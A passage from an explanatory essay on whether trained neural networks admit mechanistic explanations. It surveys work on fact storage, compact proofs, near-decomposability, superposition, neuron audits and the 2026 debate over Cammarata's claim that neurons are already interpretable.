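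Modular addition is also a very favourable case, because the task was already known to have a one-line rule. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks, and that their analysis took a lot of manual work.

### Facts and the mechanisms that retrieve them

For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the same network memorised the answers. Over the next 8,000 passes the trigonometric circuit formed, and by about pass 14,000 the memorised solution had gone. The researchers attributed this change to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because the memorised solution needed larger weights than the circuit did. Without weight decay or something like it, the network never moved beyond memorising.

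Training can therefore replace a long list with a short rule when a rule exists, but for many facts there isn't one. Li points out that someone who knows roughly when institutions get founded can narrow a founding year to about 500 possibilities, but picking out the right one still takes about 9 bits, which no rule can reduce.

This suggests a reply to the compression argument. Perhaps most of those terabytes are a store of facts, which has to be long, while the mechanism that looks facts up is short. People understand how a telephone directory works without memorising it. Earlier research gives this picture some support, describing the blocks of neurons in transformers as memories that return a stored association when they receive the right pattern. Researchers have also located individual facts and edited them.

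In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on controlled sets of facts and found that they stored at most 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even with each parameter rounded to 8 bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Morris and colleagues got about 3.6 bits per parameter with random sequences, whereas *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 for small transformers trained on random labels. The number depends on the set-up, but all of these are far below the 16 bits that a parameter often occupies.

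Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the usual view that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They say earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned too little. They searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise every fact in random sets of between 45 and 49,920 facts, and found that the required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

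The headline comparison concerns width, so it doesn't show that a network can store arbitrary facts with almost no increase in its total size. The table that holds a row of weights for each entity, which Basareh and colleagues count separately, also grows with the dataset, so the whole network still grows as facts are added. Basareh and colleagues also found that transformers needed less capacity when the facts had some structure, for instance when a relation always held in both directions. A real store of facts probably has some structure of this kind, which makes it somewhat more compressible than a list of random facts.

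Li provides evidence that facts and skills are different kinds of content, since only skills seem to compress as training methods improve. Li asked a large number of models 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. Among 100 open models with known release dates, newer models were no more accurate than older ones of the same size, although newer small models had caught up with older large ones on tests of reasoning.

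However, Li chose questions whose answers nobody could work out, so the results don't show what share of a model such facts take up. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the share is tiny, because structured knowledge crowds out random facts and leaves room for them that is orders of magnitude below the parameter count. If that is right, the directory reply is much weaker. Removing the directory would leave most of the model, and nobody has shown that the rest can be explained briefly. Instead of tidy rules, much of it may be a vast number of partial regularities about which words go together or which shapes suggest a person, similar to the driver's reasons for choosing a parking space.

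### How much one person has to hold

The second premise, that an explanation has to fit in a paragraph, is stricter than any standard scientists set themselves. Students learn the MOS 6502 processor one level at a time, for instance, and need only a page or so for each level. The complete account can be as long as a book, or longer if several people divide it between them. A thousand-page textbook holds about 3 megabytes of text, some 3,000 times the essay's limit, though a terabyte is still over 300,000 times larger than the textbook.

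Kästner and Crook rely on repetition to close more of the gap. They agree that nobody could inspect the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, one at a time. But researchers look for patterns, and one pattern may involve many parameters and recur in many places, which sharply reduces the effective complexity. In terms of description length, if a pattern takes $m$ bits to describe and each of its $n$ copies takes $v$ bits to say where it is and how it differs, the total is

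$$m + nv \quad \text{instead of} \quad nm$$

The saving is large if $v$ is small. For the ten curve detectors, $v$ has to cover an angle and every small weight that differs between the copies, including the many that nobody has explained. This makes $v$ larger than it first appears.

They also think that fairly abstract descriptions may sometimes be enough. This seems right, but it means accepting a larger $\varepsilon$, which is a little at odds with their aim of capturing a model's entire functional structure.

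Learning a system in levels also requires being able to use one level without constantly checking the one below. Chip designers make this possible by treating a voltage slightly under its proper value as a 1, so each gate removes small errors before passing the signal on. Nobody has deliberately built that safeguard into a trained network.

### Measuring an explanation by the proofs it allows

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a way to measure how much an explanation compresses. Running a network on every possible input establishes its accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but this takes a great deal of computation. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with much less. The researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations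 needed to check it. Where the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst case, so a vague or false explanation yields a weak guarantee.

They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and give the largest. There are almost 17 million possible inputs, and the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of them on average. The mechanism is simple. The head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to any number as to the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to most. Using more or less of this knowledge, the researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof, of which three give a fair idea of the range:

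| Proof | What it relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Dimensions left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing, since it runs every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% | About 1 billion |
| Cubic | The network's division into separate paths, and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters | About 34 million | 95.3% | About 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | The whole mechanism, including how attention rises with the size of the number | About 2 million | 70.2% | About 8,000 |

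The last column counts the free quantities someone would still have to measure after accepting the explanation. The cubic proof uses a little understanding of the network to become about four million times shorter than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by another 25 points, and some further shortcuts bring it down to around 30 per cent. More faithful explanations also gave better guarantees at the same length. One family of proofs treats attention as depending on a single direction, and these proofs did better on networks where that was closer to true, although the relationship was fairly loose.

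The main obstacle was unstructured error. Attention in these networks comes from multiplying several matrices together, and a simple approximation of the product is very accurate. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. In practice the errors don't combine that way, and the researchers suspect that in many cases there is no short, readable reason why.

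This is more troubling for defenders of whole-system explanation than the original compression argument, because an explanation could be short and correct while the justification for trusting it is long. It also raises a doubt about learning a network in levels, since leaving out the lower levels is safe only if the errors don't build up. But a worst-case proof is a very high standard. Physiologists explain the heart without proving anything about it, and Gross and colleagues suggest settling for arguments about typical cases.

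### Follow-ups from 2024 to 2026

Later researchers have used proof length mainly to compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies small networks that learn to combine operations such as reorderings of a set. It converts earlier interpretations and a new one into proofs, and the new one gives tighter bounds with shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because an explanation must be both accurate and simple to score well.

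Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, used the same standard to expose a gap in the modular addition result. Nanda and colleagues had described what goes into the neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons get from one to the other. Yip and colleagues studied a close relative of that network, which adds modulo 59 and has fixed attention. They found that its neurons approximate an integral:

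$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron supplies the area of one thin rectangle under the curve, and the rectangles add up to the cosine score that the network needs. This let the researchers bound the approximation error without trying every input, in time proportional to the number of parameters. The explanation also doesn't get longer as the network gets wider, since extra neurons just make the rectangles thinner.

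Larger models are another matter. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to remove the need to write each proof by hand, by starting from a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that reconstructs many layers at once from a single set of features. The proof carries an error bound from layer to layer:

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most that layer $l$ can magnify an existing error and $\delta_l$ is the new error it adds. If every layer could double the error and added 0.01 of its own, the bound after ten layers would be above 10. For the models in the study, including a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the bounds are informative within a single block of neurons and vacuous for the whole model.

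Much of the error comes from interactions between features. The strongest feature accounted for only 30 per cent of the total feature input to a typical neuron, so a proof that considers features one at a time misses most of that input. A penalty during the crosscoder's training raised that share to 60 per cent with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, so part of the problem may be how researchers extract features. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has a more modest aim, certifying statements about attention only for small neighbourhoods around a particular input.

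In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. To judge an explanation of a network, ARC adds up, in bits, how surprising the explanation's checks are and how surprising the network's accuracy remains once someone has the explanation. It calls the network fully understood if the total is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights.

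One of the networks has 10 parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers, with about one error in 13,000. Its explanation requires 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing pairs of coefficients, and 22 for confirming that two further pairs are equal to within one part in 2,048. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about as much information as training had to supply, so ARC counts the network as understood. But the method checks each region of inputs separately, and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In a much deeper network, this kind of explanation would be longer than the list of weights.

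ARC more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432 that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do, and used the idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 per cent for the trained one. But they couldn't match most of the trained neurons to the hand-built ones, so although a short method for the task exists, it doesn't explain how the trained network does it. This network has about one five-hundredth as many weights as the one that learned modular addition, so although ARC's standard is stricter, the number of parameters is not what makes a network hard to explain.

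## Whether a network divides into parts with describable jobs

ARC's researchers may just have needed more time to explain the other 11 hidden neurons in that network. But some of those neurons may have no job of their own, and critics suspect the same of trained networks in general. Their objection runs roughly like this:

1. A mechanistic explanation gives each part of a system a job and shows how the jobs combine.
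2. This works only if the parts have distinct jobs that people can describe one at a time.
3. In a trained network, every unit contributes to many jobs and every job draws on many units.
4. So a trained network has no mechanistic explanation.

The third premise contains two claims, that a network divides into parts and that those parts have describable jobs. Evidence against one may not count against the other. A neuron's job is hard to describe if the neuron responds to several unrelated things. When a piece of knowledge depends on hundreds of neurons, an account of it will be long, even if each neuron has a clear job.

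### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, made the second premise more precise in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon imagined a building with fairly good insulation between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. If temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles in one room soon reach almost the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. Over an hour or so, someone can predict a cubicle's temperature without considering the other rooms. Over several days, the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures.

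Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. If $x_i$ is the state of part $i$, a simple version is

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = A_i x_i + \varepsilon \sum_{j \ne i} B_{ij} x_j$$

where $A_i$ describes the influences inside the part, $B_{ij}$ describes the influence of part $j$ on part $i$, and $\varepsilon$ sets how strong the outside influences are compared with the inside ones. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the parts are independent. When $\varepsilon$ is small, studying each part alone gives nearly the right answer, and the answer gets steadily worse as $\varepsilon$ grows.

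In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), Bechtel and Richardson base an account of scientific discovery on decomposition and localisation, which they treat as assumptions that may prove false. Scientists assume that a system is nearly decomposable, look for parts with separate functions, and learn from how the assumption fails. In some systems, the parts constrain one another so much that their functions make sense only together. Bechtel and Richardson considered the neural networks of their day a hard case because a network's units may not perform a recognisable step of the task.

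The second premise is too strong because near-decomposability comes in degrees. A network that divides imperfectly would still have an explanation, though an imperfect one. How well a real network divides is an empirical question that its wiring doesn't settle. Each component of a transformer can read whatever earlier components have added to the running total, so any division has to lie in how strongly the components influence one another, which is determined by training.

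Whether a network divides into parts with describable jobs also depends on what counts as a part. Shafran, Geiger and Geva, in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, use groups of neurons as the units, while researchers who use sparse autoencoders choose directions in activation space. Single neurons are the most natural candidates because the network computes with them, but for several years most researchers thought they were hopeless as units.

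### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

In an early study, DeepMind researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers, singly and in groups, and measured how much performance fell. They expected the neurons with clear meanings, such as "cat neurons", to matter most. According to The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018), deleting those neurons made little difference. A small effect is weak evidence that a neuron does nothing, because researchers have since learned that other parts of a network can compensate for its loss. Still, the result suggested that the neurons with clear meanings might be of minor importance.

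The InceptionV1 neuron that fired for cat faces and the fronts of cars was more worrying, because it seemed to have two jobs with nothing in common. The leading explanation was superposition, and in 2022 researchers at Anthropic and Harvard showed how a toy network could come to overlap unrelated features. The network receives a list of features $x$, most of which are zero on any given input, squeezes them into fewer dimensions, and tries to reconstruct the list:

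$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to bring $x'$ as close to $x$ as possible. Suppose there are five features and $h$ has only two dimensions. If the features are often active, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. If they are rarely active, it stores all five as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

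Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, its two neighbours each receive a false signal of $\cos 72° = 0.31$, and the two features at the far corners each receive $\cos 144° = -0.81$. The ReLU removes the negative signals, and a bias of $-0.31$ removes the positive ones. The bias also lowers the active feature's output by 0.31, but slightly larger weights make up for this.

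The scheme fails when the first and third features are active together. They largely cancel each other out, while the second feature, which lies between them, receives 0.31 from each. The network's output then shows only the second feature, which is absent from the input. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives the example of a network that mistakes "dog" and "heart" together for "apple". Such mistakes do little harm if they are rare. Two independent features that each occur on 1 per cent of inputs occur together on one input in 10,000. Larger networks also have many more dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between two randomly chosen directions is typically only about 0.03, so a great many features can share the space with little interference.

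This is a problem for anyone trying to understand a network by studying its individual neurons. In the pentagon, each of the two neurons responds to at least four of the five features, and those features may have nothing in common except that they rarely occur together.

The toy network shows that superposition can happen, but not that it explains any particular neuron in a real model. Its features were independent because the researchers made them so. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, point out that most work on superposition has made similar idealisations, and they examine how correlations between features affect it. Neurons can also be polysemantic without any superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. If a network stores two features in two neurons but rotates both feature directions by 45 degrees,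 each neuron responds to both features, even though each feature could have had its own neuron.

The largest audit of neurons seemed to confirm that few have jobs that can be described briefly. In 2023, OpenAI researchers showed GPT-4 passages of text together with the activations of a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and asked it for a short explanation of what made the neuron fire. They then had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations on other passages from the explanation alone, and scored the predictions by how well they correlated with the real activations. Of the 307,200 neurons, about 5,200, or 1.7 per cent, had explanations that scored above 0.7. A score of 0.7 means that the explanation accounts for roughly half of the variation in the neuron's activations. The test included the passages that activated each neuron most, which made high scores easier to reach. On randomly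 chosen passages, only 732 neurons had explanations that scored above 0.7.

In the same year, a team at Anthropic rated neurons in a small one-layer language model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* called uninterpretable neurons "a serious roadblock" and proposed dictionaries of features as a way past it. Most of the field adopted this approach. By 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, the field had become pessimistic again, partly because different teams extracted different dictionaries from the same model.

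### The cat and car neuron, read again

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata published a long essay arguing that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata had co-written *Zoom In*, the article that made the cat and car neuron famous, and had started the 2023 audit at OpenAI. He now works at Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability products and reached a valuation of $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Goodfire has a commercial interest in networks turning out to be readable, but Cammarata was also admitting a well-known mistake of his own, which is an unusual way to promote a product.

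In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that a neuron that fires for cats and the fronts of cars detects a V shape. Cats have pointed faces, and the front of a car comes to a point when seen at an angle. The neuron also fires for fox faces, flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it doesn't fire for the face of a Dobermann or the shell of a snail. Cammarata, quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, says he had looked hundreds of times at the images that excite the neuron, and saw the shape within seconds of asking what one thing they might share.

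A person who looks long enough can always find a description that fits any two things. The V shape is better than that because it also predicts the neuron's responses to the pool table and the bullet train, which a detector of cats and cars should not respond to. But detecting V shapes may not be the neuron's whole job. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share. Showing the neuron a plain V on a blank background would help to tell whether it detects the shape itself or only pointed cats and cars, much as drawn curves helped in testing the curve detectors.

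Cammarata also rejects the main example of superposition in *Zoom In*, the car detector whose signal spread into dog neurons. He says that nothing in the later layers uses that combination of dog neurons, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit like it. If so, the best-known evidence for superposition in a real image model was a single misinterpreted case. Still, at least some of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons combine separable things, since Gorton found that sparse autoencoders could split some of those in the early layers into cleaner components.

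Cammarata's retraining experiments seem stronger than either reinterpretation. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable. Cammarata kept the model's size and training data the same but changed the architecture in ways that researchers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret, which suggests that a fault in the original design had made the layer hard to interpret.

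Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were occurring, each neuron in a smaller network should represent more unrelated things. Instead, he found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several for specific cars. Whether a neuron is easy to interpret is a matter of judgement, but readers can browse the retrained network and judge for themselves.

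### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata attributes most of the apparent polysemanticity that remains to what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron comes to respond to patterns related to the ones it already detects, and may then extend to patterns related to those. One language neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might conclude that it responded to unrelated things.

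Another neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr". A neuron can therefore look polysemantic because the observer can't read the text that activates it.

Under superposition, knowing some of the things that excite a neuron gives almost no clue to the rest, whereas under recursive generalisation it gives a good clue, because each branch of the neuron's responses grew from something similar. Recursive generalisation would therefore make neurons much easier to explain, though perhaps not as easy as "one job" implies. After many small, reasonable steps, a neuron can respond to things very different from those it started with, and a complete description still has to include every branch.

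### How many neurons have one main job

Neurons in many recent language models differ from the simple ones in older image networks. Their activation is the product of two numbers:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x) \times (u \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the neuron's input, $g$ and $u$ are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a smoothed version of the ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate that is mostly open or shut, and the second can be positive or negative, so the neuron can fire strongly in either direction. Cammarata treats the two directions as separate poles, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles with one job each rather than a polysemantic neuron.

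In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata and colleagues estimate that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and between 2 and 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata has also returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and reckons that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Many people set these figures beside the 1.7 per cent from 2023, but the audits measured different things:

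| Audit | What the auditors examined | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL | A written explanation predicted activations with a score above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | 500 neurons of GPT-2 XL | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Poles of neurons in Qwen3-32B | The pole has one main job, perhaps with small related offshoots | About 90% |

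A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail the 2023 test, for instance if nobody can state that meaning precisely enough to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each word. thezvi, who thinks the essay is good work, says the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a like-for-like comparison. The GPT-2 XL figures at least concern the same model. The margin of error for a random sample of 500 is only about four percentage points, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from what the auditors counted as one meaning.

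Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, mainly objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata's own notes partly support this objection. He writes that the share of neurons with one job depends on how weak an activation the auditor counts and on what the auditor considers one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When he examined smaller samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97 per cent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He thinks the exact score matters little and added a number because early reviewers wanted one.

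That last point is fair if the question is whether networks pack things together arbitrarily, since related offshoots are not evidence that they do. But weak activations are also part of what a neuron does, so the point is less fair if the question is whether someone can write down what a neuron does. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review's reporting, relays two harsher verdicts on the essay. Potts said it amounts to little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC said that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

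*Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that, in the language models it examines, even the neurons most important for a given concept are consistently polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several concepts. Different concepts tend to activate such a neuron at different strengths, with little overlap. If that is typical, someone who looks only at a neuron's strongest activations would see one concept and miss the others.

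### Testing neurons by prediction

On 10 November, Cammarata and four Goodfire colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical study that relies less on anyone's sense of what counts as one thing. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts. They tested three ways in which neurons could have turned out to be the wrong parts to study.

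To test whether individual neurons have identifiable roles or only large clusters of them matter, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts on each forward pass. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent. The experts' contribution to prediction therefore comes mostly from the strong activations, at least on average. A small average increase in loss could still hide serious damage to a rare ability.

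Neurons could also have responded to too many different things for a short description to cover. Besides examining the text that activates a neuron, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove it on each occasion and which later ones used its output, then grouped the occasions into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all the causal effect. One neuron's main mode is for Colorado, but it also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Modes are a better criterion than whether a list of examples looks unified, because they depend on what the network does with the neuron. The researchers still say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

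Finally, the descriptions might have been too vague to predict anything. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and other models then used the descriptions in three tasks:

- They judged whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and were right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- They predicted a neuron's activation word by word where it fires strongly. The researchers switched the neuron off and put the predicted activations in its place, which undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone.
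- They wrote new text that excited the neurons more than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the easiest, because even a vague description such as "something about sport" would often distinguish the right passage from a random one. The word-by-word test is more impressive, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues themselves report that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more precisely they can describe it. All of the results also depend on the text the researchers used. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises this as a problem for anyone who hopes to predict behaviour in unusual situations.

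### What a neuron adds to the model's output

Work from outside Goodfire supports part of the new view. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone, of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Lisa Dunlap, of Anthropic, studied the outputs of neurons in a transformer. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the running total, scaled by its activation, whatever made it fire. Shone and Dunlap translated these lists into words with a tool called the J-lens.

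One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", though it looks clearly polysemantic if judged only by its inputs. An automated description of what makes the neuron fire, of the kind that earlier audits used, doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. That makes it easier to relate neurons in different layers. Earlier work had suggested that each layer might use its own code.

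These results support a narrower claim than "one neuron, one meaning". The Gospel author and the password cracker share only the name "John", and the researchers count the neuron as adding one concept because of that shared name. That is the right way to count when explaining why the model writes "John", but it helps much less with predicting when the neuron will fire, because someone would still have to list the contexts.

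Their third finding concerns the other half of the objection's third premise, that every job draws on many units. Shone and Dunlap switched off neurons to make the model get facts wrong, and it usually took many neurons. The neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact. So facts really are spread out, as critics say, but over parts that people can read. (In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they test whether such neurons are useful for safety work.)

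### Readable neurons in very large numbers

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a small independent group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number in use still rose steeply. The same happened in all four families of dense models, which are models without separate experts:

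| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The inneratom-ai group also found that Goodfire's headline figure of 7.8 per cent leaves out one expert, which is always on and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under their rule. Choosing which neurons to keep across the whole model, instead of layer by layer, lowers the share needed to 12 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already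 sorted similar tokens together. The group hasn't yet run that check on Goodfire's model and says the result may differ.

This bears on how much readable neurons would explain, not on whether individual neurons are readable, which the group plans to test separately. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token. Describing each in 15 words would take more than four million words, and the descriptions would still not explain how the neurons interact. That somewhat overstates the problem, since many of the same neurons will be used for other tokens, and a specific behaviour may depend on far fewer. The group credits the research lab Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful.

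Near-decomposability also depends on how the parts interact. Even if every part has a describable job, the parts may interact too strongly to be studied one at a time. Nanda makes the related point that a full understanding has to explain how neurons connect into circuits. Nanda also worries that a readable neuron may have another role that nobody has noticed.

Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Goodfire's other research suggests that they matter a good deal. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* reports that models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as loops in activation space, and the years of history as a smooth curve. A neuron might respond to one stretch of that curve, such as the 1920s, and have a clear description. But the order of the years is represented across many neurons together, so someone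 who read them one at a time could miss it.

### Parts that people have no concepts for

A part could have a single, distinct job that nobody can state. Networks learn whatever regularities help them predict, and people may not already have concepts for all of them. The philosopher Florian Boge raised a similar worry in *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament* (2022). Boge distinguishes being unable to follow how a network learns from not knowing what it has learned, and warns that scientists might use a network to predict new phenomena successfully and still lack the concepts to understand them.

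The neuron studies suggest that people can often describe what a neuron tracks even when no single word exists for it. Cammarata describes in a sentence one neuron that tracks something English has no word for, a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. He says that neurons for such social cues and feelings are among the most common his team has found. When he is stuck, it often helps him to ask how he would describe a neuron if he couldn't use lists of nouns. The original InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons for poses that cars, dogs and other objects share, which to his knowledge nobody had noticed before. But the neurons that people manage to describe are a biased sample. Any that lie beyond human concepts would be among the few per cent that nobody has explained, or would have a plausible description that is slightly wrong.

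In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed inventing new words. They add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it, until the word reliably produces some behaviour, such as answers of a certain length. In later work, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain such words. Some models offered synonyms that a human reader would see as unrelated but that have a similar effect in a prompt. So a new word can give people control over something in the model before they know exactly what it is.

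Chess provides the best evidence that people can learn a concept from a network. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated the line of play it chose from a worse alternative. They kept only the directions that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples, and discarded those that resembled patterns in human games too closely.

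Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tried again on new ones. All four did better the second time. The study had only four players, practice may explain some of the improvement, and the researchers had selected concepts that were teachable. But the grandmasters learned from examples without a definition, so people may be able to learn a concept that nobody has put into words. These learners were among the world's best players, and anyone can check a chess move with a computer. Few of the features in a language model have comparable experts to study them or such an easy way to check what those experts learn.

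### Networks trained to divide more cleanly

Developers can also train a network so that it divides more cleanly. OpenAI researchers described one method in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which limits how many other parts it can influence.

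The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code and searched each model for the smallest circuit that could still do each task. In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works in two steps:

1. Near the start of the model, one neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and a second has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks.
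2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

Deleting these few parts destroys the behaviour, and keeping only them preserves it. On average across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. This comes close to meeting Simon's definition, since the researchers reduced the number of interactions rather than just finding better names for the parts.

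Making a model's weights sparser without changing its size makes its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a tiny fraction of what leading models have. Sparse models also need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 suggests that a better architecture can make neurons readable without these drawbacks. The drawbacks come from limiting the connections between neurons, and the neuron studies leave that part of the objection largely unanswered. The OpenAI team has tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one to help explain the ordinary model, but the results are preliminary.

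## Whether several different explanations fit the same network

The evidence for the quotation-mark circuit in OpenAI's sparse model came from two tests, deleting the circuit and keeping only the circuit. That evidence is weaker if a different explanation would have passed the same tests, and some critics argue that this happens often:
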